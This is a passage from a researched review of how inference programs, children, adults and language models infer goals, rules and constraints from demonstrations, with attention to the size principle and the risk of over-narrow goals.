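Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer reward functions without using likelihoods. For each demonstrator, their method takes an upper limit on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. It keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators are within their limits, and discards the rest.

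At this stage the method does not favour narrow goals. If the commuter parks by the lift every morning, "by the lift" and "in the shade" are both still possible, as is a reward that makes every space equally good. Like Ng and Russell's original formulation, the method needs a way to avoid such uninformative rewards, so it chooses the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a worse baseline, such as someone who acts at random.

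That rule restores the preference for the narrow goal. In their theory the rewards must add up to one, so the narrow goal gives 0.1 to each space by the lift and the broad goal gives 0.01 to each shaded space. The commuter gets 0.099 more reward than a random parker under the narrow goal and 0.009 more under the broad one, so the method chooses the narrow goal without using a likelihood.

The method's main advantage is that it can combine demonstrators who make different mistakes. In one experiment, travellers crossed a grid containing 20 portals that moved them from one square to another. Each traveller knew about only one portal. As the number of travellers rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly best behaviour under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, which assumes Boltzmann noise, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Kim and colleagues explain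 that maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it is a mistake. The experiment measures accuracy, but the failure resembles mistaking a habit for a goal, since the maximum-entropy method tends to infer that travellers want to walk past a portal if nearly all of them do.

They also trained a small language model to judge sequences of calls to arithmetic tools, using demonstrators who each knew only one of five tools. Their method preferred the correct sequence to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average. The maximum-entropy method did so 32% of the time, which is worse than chance. Both experiments gave the program limits on how bad the demonstrators were, which people would often have to guess in practice.

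Schwarzer and colleagues instead train a program on examples of people whose goals are already known. Each example pairs behaviour with a reward, and the program learns to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. They prove that with enough data, its predictions become as good as those of an observer who knows exactly how people behave. In the car park, such a program could learn how often commuters who only want shade park by the lift anyway, and would favour the narrow goal only as much as those frequencies justify. But the training examples have to come from people who behave like the commuter, and someone has to know what each of them wanted.

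## Programs that infer task rules and constraints from demonstrations

The examples so far have compared a few goals listed in advance. A robot learning to lay a table with eight items has far more to consider, because there are over 400 million consistent sets of rules about which items must come before which others. Counting the ways of laying the table that each set permits would take too long, so practical programs replace a goal's size with something easier to calculate. How badly they over-restrict a task depends partly on this substitute.

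### Counting clauses

Shah and colleagues' program infers the rules for laying a dinner table, and they count the clauses in those rules. The rules are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. A clause can require that something always holds (the person's wrists stay clear of the centrepiece), that something eventually happens (the fork reaches its place), or that one step comes before another (the plate before the bowl). A person supplies the list of possible clauses. The program receives a record of when each item reached its place and returns a probability for each combination of clauses.

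A demonstration can satisfy or violate each clause, so a rule with N clauses has 2ᴺ possible outcomes, only one of which satisfies the whole rule. Shah and colleagues treat these outcomes as equally likely. In work first published in 2018, they therefore make the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the rule proportional to 2ᴺ, citing Tenenbaum's size principle as their inspiration. This likelihood requires no model of how people lay tables, so it is easy to reuse for other tasks.

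Counting clauses gives the right answer for the plate and the bowl, because "plate before bowl" is one clause, which doubles the likelihood, and it allows only one of the two possible orders. The count becomes less accurate for longer sequences because the clauses overlap. If the plate must come before the bowl and the bowl before the spoon, then the plate must come before the spoon, but the program still counts that as a third clause and doubles the likelihood again.

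| Steps in a fixed order | Pairwise clauses | Likelihood multiplied by | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 8 | 28 | about 268 million | 40,320 |

With five steps, the program calculates that each demonstration favours the fixed order over no order by 1,024 to 1. The ratio should be 120 to 1, because an indifferent demonstrator would produce that order once in 120 attempts. After three identical demonstrations, the program's combined ratio is about 600 times too high.

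The prior does little to hold this back. Under one of the priors that Shah and colleagues use, "no required order" is only about four times as probable as any particular order of five steps. After a single demonstration, the program therefore favours the order it saw over no order by about 250 to 1. (The correct count would give about 30 to 1, which is still a lot to conclude from one demonstration.)

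The clause "Stay clear of the centrepiece" doubles the likelihood even if hardly anyone would touch the centrepiece anyway. A clause that people would rarely satisfy by luck also only doubles the likelihood, when it should increase it more. A formula based on the success rate of random action, like that of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, could take this difference into account.

Shah and colleagues first tested the program on a simulated agent that visits marked points while avoiding threats. In one task the agent had to visit four points in a fixed order. They compared the clause count with a size-blind likelihood, a form of weak sampling that has a small allowance for errors and is the same for every rule that a demonstration satisfies. The clause count was better at recovering the complete rule. The size-blind version favoured simple rules that gave little information about the task,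 and it didn't narrow the candidates as more demonstrations arrived.

Another of their tasks is a better test of over-restriction, because the agent could visit five points in any order. With ten or more demonstrations, the program's top-ranked rule was correct under both of the priors they tried. This is roughly what one would expect if the agent chose its order at random and could reach every point. Each of the 20 possible rules of the form "this point before that one" would then have a 50% chance of fitting any one demonstration, so an average of 0.6 false rules would still fit after five demonstrations, and 0.02 after ten.

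People are less random than that agent. Six participants set a real table 71 times, using different items for different meals. The true rule was to put out everything the meal needed, stay clear of the centrepiece, and put down the large plate, then the small plate, then the bowl. Under one prior, the program ranked the true rule among its top five in every test. Under another, which favours long chains of ordered steps, the top-ranked rule after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to go down before the spoon.

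Four of the 71 demonstrations broke this requirement. The program can keep a rule despite violations because Shah and colleagues set the penalty so that one violation cancels four demonstrations that satisfy the rule. If that holds for this requirement on its own, the four violations cancelled 16 of the 67 demonstrations that met it and left 51 in its favour.

The participants probably just tended to pick up the fork first. With only six participants, a few people's habits could account for dozens of demonstrations, but the program treats each demonstration as independent. Some of the 67 may also have satisfied the clause only because the meal needed no fork, but the clause still doubles the likelihood in those cases.

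The 2021 version of the program can also learn from failures. Shah and colleagues simulated 24 air-combat exercises, and an expert marked which of three objectives each one met. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The program learned a rule for this objective that also required shooting down 75% of the enemy fighters and releasing the strike aircraft's weapons. Neither was necessary, but both often happened in missions that met the objective.

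Negative examples don't solve this problem. A failed mission can show that a rule is too broad, but only a successful mission that broke the extra requirement could show that it is too narrow. The program's prior also gave each of these candidate requirements an 80% chance of belonging to the rule.

### The most specific rule of a given length

Shah and colleagues' program can only combine clauses from a list. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, search the whole of linear temporal logic without using probabilities. Choosing the shortest formula that fits the positive examples would always give "true", which permits everything, and choosing the most specific would give a list of the examples. To avoid both, Roy and colleagues limit the formula's length, measured by its number of distinct parts. Among the formulas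 within the limit that fit every example, they then look for one such that no other permits only some of the behaviours it permits.

In this method, one formula is smaller than another only if the other permits everything the first does. The method prefers a smaller formula just as strongly when it rules out one extra behaviour as when it rules out half of them, and a thousand identical demonstrations count for no more than one. Often neither of two formulas is smaller by this definition, so several answers can be equally good, and the program returns one of them.

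The search starts with the formula "true", which permits every behaviour. A solver for logical constraints then looks for another formula that fits the examples and rules out something the current formula permits. If the current formula permits everything the new one does, the new one is narrower and replaces it. Otherwise, the program constructs a behaviour that the new formula permits and the current one forbids, and adds it to a list of negative examples. The solver must then avoid formulas that permit anything on the list. The search ends when the solver finds no more candidates.

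Suppose every example includes a plate followed by a bowl, and the current formula is "the bowl goes on the table at some point". The formula "the plate goes on, and later the bowl" is narrower, so the program adopts it. "The plate goes on at some point" is not narrower, because it permits a plate with no bowl, so the program adds a table with a plate but no bowl to its negative examples. Nobody demonstrated that such a table was unacceptable. The program constructed that example because it favours narrow formulas, so it isn't independent evidence that the narrow formula is right.

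The length limit acts as a prior, but a much cruder one, because all formulas within the limit are equally acceptable and all longer ones are excluded. Raising the limit can narrow the answer, and with a high enough limit the program returns a formula that permits only the examples.

To guarantee the most specific formula, part of the search has to cover behaviours up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps long for formulas with ten distinct parts. Roy and colleagues limited it to eight steps and gave up the guarantee. They tested this version on 12 common rules, such as "this event never happens", with 10,000 examples of each. The learned formula was at least as specific as the true one for five of the 12. A simpler version, which relies entirely on constructed examples to guide the search, did so for three.

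In the other seven cases, the learned formula permitted something the true rule forbids. So even a program designed to find narrow rules can return one that is too broad in some respect. The shortcut may be partly responsible, but a formula can also be narrower than the truth in one way and broader in another. Roy and colleagues don't report how many of the five were exactly right rather than too narrow.

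Roy and colleagues also ran their program on simulated drone flights, and one formula it found was that a change in yaw (the direction the nose points) always comes with a change in roll. This may be a result of how the aircraft turns rather than a rule anyone was trying to follow. A program with a model of the aircraft could distinguish the two, because it would calculate that the rule excludes almost nothing the drone could do. Their program has no such model, so it gives the formula full credit for every sequence of events the formula excludes, even those the drone could not produce.

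Few methods learn temporal rules from positive examples alone. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, compare a dozen approaches, of which only two do so. One is the method of Roy and colleagues, and the other uses cost functions specific to the task to find a formula that describes the examples tightly. Both assume that every example satisfies the rule. All the approaches in the comparison that tolerate errors also need negative examples. (Shah and colleagues' method needs no negative examples and tolerates errors, but Neider and Roy list it separately, among methods that restrict the form of the rule in advance.)

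### Forbidding what the demonstrator never did

Scobee and Sastry's program is given the demonstrator's goal and has to infer only the prohibitions. This lets them measure size more directly, by calculating how people would probably behave if nothing were prohibited.

Suppose 20% of unconstrained walkers would cross a certain patch of floor, but nobody in the demonstrations does. If the program adds a constraint forbidding that patch, it redistributes the probability of those walks over the remaining 80%. Each demonstration then becomes 1.25 times as likely (1/0.8), so ten demonstrations together are about 9 times as likely with the constraint as without it.

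The same calculation applies to every other patch that nobody crossed. If the program can forbid any combination of places and actions, the likelihood is always highest when it forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry suggest that a person could supply a library of plausible constraints, or the program could subtract a penalty for each constraint it adds. Comparing every combination of constraints would take too long, so they have the program add them one at a time.

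Each candidate constraint forbids a single location, action or feature of the environment. Of the candidates that no demonstration breaks, the program adds the one that the largest share of expected trajectories would break. It then recalculates the expected trajectories and repeats. This search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available step each time without looking ahead. The chosen constraints always remove at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size. This guarantees a reasonably high likelihood, but it doesn't guarantee that the constraints are real.

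The search stops when the next constraint would improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour by less than a threshold. Scobee and Sastry measure the match by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and mostly use a threshold of 0.1. With natural logarithms, a constraint that removes a share q of the remaining probability improves the match by ln(1/(1 − q)), so at this threshold the search continues as long as the next constraint removes more than about 9.5% of the remaining probability.

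This cut-off doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, but the strength of the evidence does. The next table shows the likelihood ratio in favour of a constraint that only just passes. It also shows the share of the probability a constraint would have to remove to pass if the observer thought it about a thousand times (10 bits) less probable than its absence.

| Demonstrations | Likelihood ratio at the 0.1 threshold | Share needed to overcome a 10-bit prior |
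|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 50% |
| 100 | about 22,000 | 6.7% |

The fixed threshold allows constraints to be accepted on very weak evidence when there are a few demonstrations, but it is stricter than the 10-bit prior when there are a hundred. Lowering the threshold as the number of demonstrations grows would make more sense.

Scobee and Sastry's simulations show the same weakness with small samples. Their simulated agents crossed a nine-by-nine grid. The proportion of false constraints fell as the number of demonstrations rose or as the threshold became stricter. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the program's predictions matched the demonstrations closely, but many of its constraints were false. It also missed a real prohibition on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that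 move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence that it was prohibited.

They then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had first used recordings of people walking there without the obstacle to learn how people normally cross the space, which lets the program discount some habits that have nothing to do with a prohibition. The program found the obstacle, but it also marked three squares of clear floor as forbidden. It missed some squares of the obstacle because people were already unlikely to reach them. A lower threshold would have caught more of those squares, but it might also have added more false constraints.

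Unlike Shah and colleagues' program, this one allows no exceptions. If even one volunteer in a hundred steps on a forbidden square, the program cannot infer that the square is forbidden.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to settings where actions have uncertain results. A careful driver on an icy road can't rule out a skid, so a constraint limits the probability that any action leads to the forbidden state. McPherson and colleagues prove that lowering this limit never makes the demonstrations less likely, as long as they stay within it. Their program therefore sets each limit as low as the demonstrations allow, unless that would leave some situation with no permitted action.

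The size principle can lead a program to overestimate a demonstrator's caution. If a driver would accept a 25% chance of skidding but never had reason to take more than a 4% chance, the program may conclude that 4% is her limit. McPherson and colleagues fixed the limit in advance in their experiment, so they didn't test how accurately a program can infer it, but their program did infer a false constraint. With 100 simulated demonstrations, the fifth constraint it chose was real, but the sixth was a false one at the edge of the area the demonstrators had covered, while real constraints farther out went undetected. The gains in likelihood had already dropped off after the fourth, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the sixth might have excluded the fifth as well.

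Later programs, in work called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, use neural networks to recognise forbidden behaviour in problems with too many situations to list. To limit excess constraints, these programs often subtract a penalty for the amount of behaviour they forbid, so a restriction helps only if it raises the likelihood by more than it adds to the penalty. Someone still has to choose the size of the penalty, just as Scobee and Sastry had to choose a threshold.

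### Scoring explanations with a planner

In all these methods, a person has to decide in advance what the rules can refer to. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) use a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, to do much of this. Their system learns a task for a robot arm from one to three demonstrations. It reconstructs the objects in the scene, and the vision-language model writes short programs that might explain what the demonstrator was doing, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order".

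A planner then helps score each explanation. The vision-language model receives the scores and information about what went wrong, then revises its suggestions. After several rounds, the system keeps the highest-scoring explanation. In a new room, the robot plans its own movements to satisfy that explanation instead of copying the demonstrator's.

The score approximates a likelihood. An explanation gets a likelihood of zero if any demonstration fails to satisfy it. Otherwise, the planner searches for other ways the demonstrator could have achieved the same goal. An unnecessary detour lowers the goal's score, as in the maze experiments, and so do movements that take more effort.

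Zandonati and colleagues compare plans by adding up the good ways of carrying out each one, giving more weight to the more efficient ways. A plan with many good executions therefore scores higher than one that works only if everything goes perfectly. They justify this by saying that people tend to prefer plans they can carry out reliably. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's softened maximum also favours plans with many good executions.

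They also include a separate term for size. Suppose a person puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. The system compares three increasingly narrow goals: putting the mug down, putting it on the coaster, and putting it on the coaster while keeping it upright. The planner generates many good ways of achieving each goal, and the system measures what share of them also satisfy the next goal.

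If 10% of the good ways to put the mug down leave it on the coaster, requiring the coaster multiplies the likelihood by 10. If 5% of the good ways to put it on the coaster also keep it upright, requiring it to stay upright multiplies the likelihood by another 20. The demonstration is therefore 200 times as likely under the narrowest goal as under the broadest. Estimating this ratio in two steps helps because a sample of ways to put the mug down might include none that satisfy the narrowest goal.

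The system needs this extra term because a planner told to keep the mug upright will generate only upright movements. If the system used only those samples, the narrow goal would look as easy to satisfy as the broad one, and the size penalty on the broad goal would disappear. The system therefore has to test the narrow goal on movements that the planner generated for a broader one.

The result depends on what the planner does when it is given no constraint. If it often tilts the mug then, an upright mug will look like strong evidence of a deliberate constraint. But people usually carry mugs upright out of habit, whether or not the task requires it, so the system can wrongly infer a goal from a habit, as in the supper table example.

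The vision-language model provides some protection because it tends to suggest things that people plausibly want. The system can also use a prior that favours simpler programs. However, the model writes its explanations after seeing the demonstrations, and the scores only compare explanations in the current pool, so the system can't choose the broader goal if it isn't in the pool.

Zandonati and colleagues tested the system on 35 simulated tasks in which a person moves coloured shapes around a table. Of these, 25 are mainly spatial, and the other ten add elements such as counting and conditions. Many of the possible goals are nested. For example, a shape in the top-left corner is also at the top and on the left, so a single demonstration fits all three descriptions. The next table shows how often the robot's behaviour satisfied the true goal in new layouts. The comparison system used the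 same kind of vision-language model but revised its explanations without the planner's scores.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| With counting and conditions | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Extra demonstrations helped much more when the system could score its explanations. But the comparison removed all of the planner's feedback, so it doesn't show how much the size term contributes. Zandonati and colleagues also don't report how many of the wrong explanations were too narrow. People found the tasks difficult too, and the system identified the true goal more often after three demonstrations than people did after one.

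On a real robot arm, the system inferred the correct explanation for three of four long tidying tasks from a single demonstration. With three demonstrations, it still inferred three of the four correctly, but its success rate in new scenes rose from 42% to 57%. Without the planner's scores, it never found a correct explanation, and its success rate with three demonstrations was 10%.

The version without scores did better when the researchers gave the vision-language model less information about the scene. Zandonati and colleagues think the model had been fitting its explanations too closely to the scene in the demonstration. Such overfitting can make an inferred goal too narrow even without a size penalty.

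Some of the remaining failures were unrelated to inference: the robot sometimes missed or dropped an object, and in cluttered scenes the planner couldn't always find a way to satisfy the explanation. But the requirement that a demonstration satisfy the goal is a more basic limitation. If someone carries a mug to a coaster, hovers over it and then puts the mug somewhere else, the system gives zero likelihood to the coaster having been the goal. It can handle someone putting the mug in the wrong place and then correcting the mistake, because the demonstration as a whole still achieves the goal.

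The system also discards every explanation except the best one before the robot acts, even if a broader explanation scored almost as well.

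## Whether people and language models narrow goals in this way

A program favours narrow goals because its designers gave it the size principle or a model of the demonstrator that implies it. Experiments can test whether people do the same when they watch a stranger lay a table. The most direct is the 2017 study by Velez-Ginorio and colleagues.

Thirty-three people saw 19 pictures of an agent visiting one or more of three places, A, B and C. Eight pictures covered one day and 11 covered two. For each picture, people rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they believed the agent had each of three desires. The desires combined the places with "and", "or" and "then", as in "A or B, then C".

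Velez-Ginorio and colleagues' model divides the probability among the ways of fulfilling a desire, as in the example of Bob's breakfast, and gives less to those that take more effort. Its prior favours desires with short descriptions. They compared it with a size-blind model, which had the same prior but gave a likelihood of 1 to every desire that the behaviour fulfilled. The full model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.92, and the size-blind model's at 0.80.

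In one picture, the agent goes to A and then to C, which are equally near her starting point. Her behaviour favours "A then C" over "A and C" by about two to one, as the mechanic's did. People also rated "A then C" higher. When the agent did the same thing on a second day, they became more confident that the order mattered, as the full model predicted. The size-blind model's output was the same for one day as for two.

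People's confidence in "A then C" rose from the first day to the second. A preference for literal descriptions wouldn't explain this rise, because "A then C" matched the picture equally well on both days. It might explain the first day's result on its own, since "A then C" is the most literal description of what the agent did.

This evidence is still thin. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from 0.009 to 0.18, so the full model's advantage could be tiny. People rated only three desires, the ones to which the full model assigned the highest probability. They couldn't answer that the agent wanted to follow that exact path from A to C, so the experiment can't show whether people sometimes narrow a goal too far.

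### When people take the movements to be the goal

In *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) investigated when people infer something like a replay goal, where the aim is to perform the movements themselves.

In their first experiment, 128 American adults watched a cartoon character called Tim repeatedly jump, move left and come back, then jump, move right and come back. Some saw Tim do this in an empty space, while others saw coloured balls overhead and a box on each side, so that Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. They described Tim's intention in their own words, then watched one more move and said whether they had expected it. The next ball belonged in the left box, but the pattern of movements would have taken Tim to the right, so people's expectations indicated which goal they had inferred.

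In three experiments, people concluded that the movements themselves were the goal only when the movements looked intentional and were not an efficient way to achieve anything else. This is a reasonable way to recognise a dance. Schachner and Carey suggest that it may also explain overimitation, in which a learner copies a demonstrator's unnecessary steps, perhaps because the learner has decided that the steps were the goal.

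They argue that people don't see dances everywhere because the huge number of possible dances must share a limited prior probability, as the replay goals did. The observer concludes that Tim is dancing only if something, such as inefficiency, counts against the ordinary goals.

The version with the balls is a fairly easy test of this explanation. Tim took the balls in a fixed order and each had one correct box, so the sorting goal permitted hardly more sequences of movements than the dance. With so little difference in size, observers should readily favour the more plausible goal. A harder test would put a box of the same colour on each side, so that Tim could sort the balls in many efficient ways, and have Tim alternate between the boxes anyway.

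### Children and rare toys

Children also consider what else someone might have done. In *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010), three- and four-year-olds watched a puppet called Squirrel take five toys of one kind, such as red discs, out of a box. That kind made up 100%, 50% or 18% of the toys in the box, depending on the child's group. The child then chose which of three toys Squirrel liked: a red disc, a blue flower or a yellow cylinder. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time.

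*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) reports how often children picked the kind of toy that Squirrel had taken. Out of two tries, they picked it 0.96 times on average when the box contained nothing else, 1.29 times when that kind made up half the box, and 1.67 times when it made up 18%. Children who guessed would have averaged 0.67.

Here the narrow goal is to get red discs and the broad goal is to get any toy. If Squirrel would take any toy, the probability of taking five red discs in a row is 1 from the first box, 1 in 32 from the second and about 1 in 5,300 from the third. The children's choices follow the same order.

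The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes a second experiment, in which toddlers of 18 to 24 months made a similar inference. An adult took five toys of one kind from a box and played with them happily. That kind made up 18% of the box in one condition and 82% in the other. The toddlers inferred that the adult had a preference only when the chosen kind was rare. Someone with no preference would take five of the common kind in a row more than a third of the time, so chance could easily explain that outcome.

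Squirrel's choice from the box with only red discs should have revealed nothing about what Squirrel liked, yet children picked the red disc slightly more often than guessing would predict. The difference may be chance, but Lucas and colleagues suggest that children realised Squirrel could have taken nothing. Their model of choice matched the children's answers more closely when they added that option. If they are right, the effect should disappear when children know that Squirrel has to take something.

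Lucas and colleagues also use the preference for narrow hypotheses to explain a change in how toddlers think about other people's tastes. In an earlier experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed pleasure at eating raw broccoli and disgust at eating crackers, then asked the child for some food. Most of the children themselves preferred the crackers. Broccoli made up 12.5% of the offers from 14-month-olds and 69% of the offers from 18-month-olds.

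The hypothesis that everyone has the same tastes permits fewer patterns of choices than the hypothesis that tastes differ. In simulations, the learner therefore favoured it after seeing only a few choices, then switched to the other hypothesis as small but consistent differences between people accumulated. So a learner can start with too narrow a hypothesis and still end up with the right one. The simulations show that the older toddlers could have changed their minds for this reason, but not that they did.

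### How closely people follow the principle

The children ranked the boxes correctly, but they were less confident than the size principle implies. Suppose a child starts out 20% sure that Squirrel wants red discs, and would pick among the three toys at random if Squirrel doesn't. After seeing five red discs come out of the half-and-half box, the child should pick the red disc 1.85 times out of two on average. The children averaged 1.29.

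Adults can be even less responsive. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, asked 41 Brown University students to compare pairs of arguments. One argument might conclude that raccoons secrete uric acid crystals because lions do, and the other because lions, tigers and house cats all do. If the animals were chosen at random from those with the property, seeing three cats suggests that only cats have it, so the longer argument should be weaker.

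The students read different accounts of where the facts came from. In the strong-sampling version, someone had opened a book at random within a section listing animals with the property. In the weak-sampling version, someone had chosen animals and tested each one. A third group got no explanation of how the animals were chosen.

| Account of where the facts came from | One animal is the stronger argument | Equally strong | Three animals are the stronger argument |
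|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sampling | 30% | 27% | 43% |
| Weak sampling | 14% | 14% | 73% |
| Not explained | 11% | 23% | 66% |

The account shifted judgments in the direction the Bayesian model predicts. But even the students who read about strong sampling followed the size principle in only 30% of their judgments and went against it in 43%. Fernbach suggests that following the principle takes deliberate effort, while the intuitive response is that more examples make an argument stronger.

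People may find the principle easier to follow when they think about goals. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues gave their participants the narrow and broad desires in writing, whereas Fernbach's students had to come up with "only cats" themselves. This is a guess, since the two experiments differed in many other ways.

Navarro, Dry and Lee propose in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* that most people assume something between strong and weak sampling. In their example, someone learning about beer tries four Australian beers, two of them the same brand, and finds that they all contain about 4.6% alcohol. If these were four independent draws from all the world's beers, they would be good evidence that beer is always between 4% and 5%. But a sensible drinker treats them as one or two draws at most, and isn't astonished by a Belgian beer at 8.5%.

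Their formula uses a parameter θ (theta), the probability that any given example really was a draw from the concept:

P(x | h) = θ/|h| + (1 − θ)/N if x belongs to h, and 0 otherwise.

Here N is the number of all possible items. This is strong sampling when θ is 1 and weak sampling when θ is 0.

There are two possible orders at the supper table, so N is 2. With θ at 0.2, a plate-first supper has a likelihood of 0.6 under the narrow goal and 0.5 under the broad one. The ratio is 1.2 instead of 2, so two plate-first suppers raise the observer's probability that the woman cares about the order from 20% to 26%, instead of to 50%.

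Navarro and colleagues tested their formula on 22 people and then on another 20. In one problem, people learned a few temperatures at which a bacterium can survive and judged whether it would survive at others. They then saw more examples and judged again. Often the new examples left at least one end of the range unchanged. Someone who assumes strong sampling should then become more doubtful that the bacterium can survive beyond that end, while someone who assumes weak sampling shouldn't change their mind.

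On average, people's probabilities for items beyond an unchanged edge fell by only 2.3 percentage points in the first experiment and 3.0 in the second. But people varied widely, with some tightening their judgments as much as strong sampling implies and others not tightening them at all. In the bacterium problem, the best-fitting θ was 0.02 for one participant and 0.47 for another. Their answers were similar after three examples but diverged as they saw more. The same person's θ could also differ between problems. The second experiment varied whether a helpful local guide had provided the examples or the participant had gathered them more or less at random, but this had no detectable effect on θ.

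A modest θ would also explain much of the gap in the children's results. The next table compares the children's average choices, out of two, with the formula's predictions, again using the 20% prior.

| Share of red discs in the box | Children | Predicted with θ = 1 | Predicted with θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 1.85 | 1.18 |
| 18% | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.82 |

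The lower θ fits much better, but the prior is only illustrative, and children who weren't paying attention might produce nearly the same numbers.

Navarro and colleagues describe θ as roughly the share of examples that count as new evidence, so that ten examples with a θ of 0.2 count as two. This approximation is poor when one hypothesis is very small. In the number game, the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 4,800 to 1 under strong sampling. If only a fifth of the evidence counted, the ratio would be about 5 to 1. With θ at 0.2, the formula gives about 140 to 1, because an example that falls in such a small set was probably drawn from it.

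This kind of caution therefore protects an observer less against extremely narrow goals than against slightly narrow ones. It also only delays the narrowing, because as long as θ is above zero, enough examples will lead the observer to the same conclusion as strong sampling.

### Language models

The closest tests of the size principle in language models use number concepts rather than goals. The number game has no demonstrator who plans, saves effort or chooses between routes, so a language model could generalise differently from numbers than from behaviour.

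Bazigaran and Sohn gave o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, each of their 255 sets of examples and asked whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged with the set. They compared the answers from o1-mini, and from people in an existing dataset, with the predictions of several Bayesian models. The table shows the average distance between answers and predictions, where 0 means identical.

| Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
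|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Ignores size | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Bets everything on the most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores the prior and bets on the concept with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

In the first column, people's answers were slightly closer to the model that ignores size, which counts somewhat against the size principle. In Tenenbaum's original experiment, removing size made the fit clearly worse. However, the first column's comparison of the two models isn't quite fair, because Bazigaran and Sohn used fixed settings for both. When they fitted the full model's settings to people's answers, its distance fell to 0.30, but they didn't do the same for the model that ignores size.

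The model that best matched o1-mini picks the smallest concept containing all the examples, however implausible that concept is. The candidate concepts included ranges as short as one number, so after the single example 43, the smallest is "43 and nothing else". Given one example, o1-mini did tend to reject every other number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a simple rule with the example.

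With more examples, o1-mini behaved more like the full model, and with four it matched the full model about as closely as people did. So the concept it inferred started as narrow as possible and broadened when a second example required it, rather than starting broad and then narrowing. DeepSeek-V3 also largely stuck to the given examples, but Llama 3 8B sometimes accepted almost every number. All of these models are old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

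A more recent study, *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026), found that language models add unnecessary conditions to the rules they infer. The study tested four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters on 48 artificial concepts. Each item had seven or eight attributes, each of which was low, medium or high. A concept might require particular levels of three attributes and ignore the rest. The models saw 100 or 200 items, half labelled as fitting the concept and half as not fitting it.

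When the models classified new items directly, they were right 67% to 83% of the time. When they had to state the rule, they never listed exactly the right attributes, and on average they named between 6.6 and 7.5 as relevant, which is nearly all of them. Applying the stated rules to new items gave only 50% to 63% accuracy, where 50% is chance.

An extra condition narrows a concept if every condition must hold but broadens it if any one is enough, so adding conditions often isn't narrowing. The models also tended to accept too many levels of the attributes they had correctly identified, which broadens a rule. The size principle couldn't be used to choose between rules here, because only one rule fitted all the labelled examples. The main results combine the sets of 100 and 200 examples, so we can't tell from them whether the stated rules became narrower with more evidence.

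Training seems able to correct the extra conditions. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model both to state rules and to classify items. On new concepts, the share of rules it stated correctly rose from 0% to 97%, and it did almost as well on types of rule it hadn't trained on. A model trained only to state rules stated them equally well, but its direct classifications fell to chance. So a language model might state a person's goal correctly but act on a different one, or act on the right goal but misstate it.

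*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested goal inference directly. Language models saw part of a sequence of actions, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, and scored a list of possible goals, about 14 on average. An answer counted as correct if the true goal received the highest score, even if other goals tied with it.

GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, from about 44% when it saw a tenth of the actions to 45% when it saw all of them. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, improved from 67% to 97%. GPT-5.4 improved from 47% to 79%, but its accuracy first fell to 37% as the share of actions it saw rose from 10% to 30%. Over the same range, the number of goals it tied for first place fell from 4.6 to 2.0. A shorter list is more likely to leave out the right goal, but a conventional program that counts the necessary steps completed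 towards each goal kept only 1.2 goals after seeing 30% of the actions and was right 59% of the time.

GPT-5.4 therefore discarded goals too quickly, but this doesn't mean that it preferred goals permitting fewer behaviours. To test that, someone could give a language model the scenes from Velez-Ginorio and colleagues' experiment and see whether it judges "A then C" more likely relative to "A and C" when the agent repeats the same route.

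Language models can also fail to apply a preference widely enough. Someone who complains that a nightclub next to their hotel kept them awake probably won't want a flat above a bar. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that language models followed users' preferences less well in new situations where the same reason applied than in the original ones. When reminded to take the user's preferences into account, several models did better in the new situations than they had in the original ones without the reminder, which suggests that they had overlooked the preference rather than read it too narrowly. The GPT-5 models also improved, but not enough to close the gap.

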